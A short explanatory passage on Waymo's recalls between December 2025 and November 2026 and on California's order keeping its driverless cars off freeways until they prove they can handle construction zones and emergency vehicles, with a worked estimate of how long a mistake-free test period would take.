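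A failure that recurs after a fix should also count for more than a first failure. Staged release depends on the company finding and correcting a problem before the next step. If the correction doesn't work, the company is relying on luck to prevent harm as the fleet grows. Between the recalls of December 2025 and November 2026, the number of Waymo vehicles affected rose by 46%, from 3,067 to 4,488, and the school-bus question remained unresolved.

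California's order allows Waymo to continue on ordinary streets but bans its driverless cars from freeways. Waymo plans to return to an earlier stage there, testing with specialists behind the wheel. The ban will last until the company shows that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The department has not published a pass mark. If it required fewer than one wrong entry in 5,000 closures and the test cars met 500 closures a week, Waymo would need 30 weeks without a mistake, and each time a specialist had to intervene would count as a mistake.
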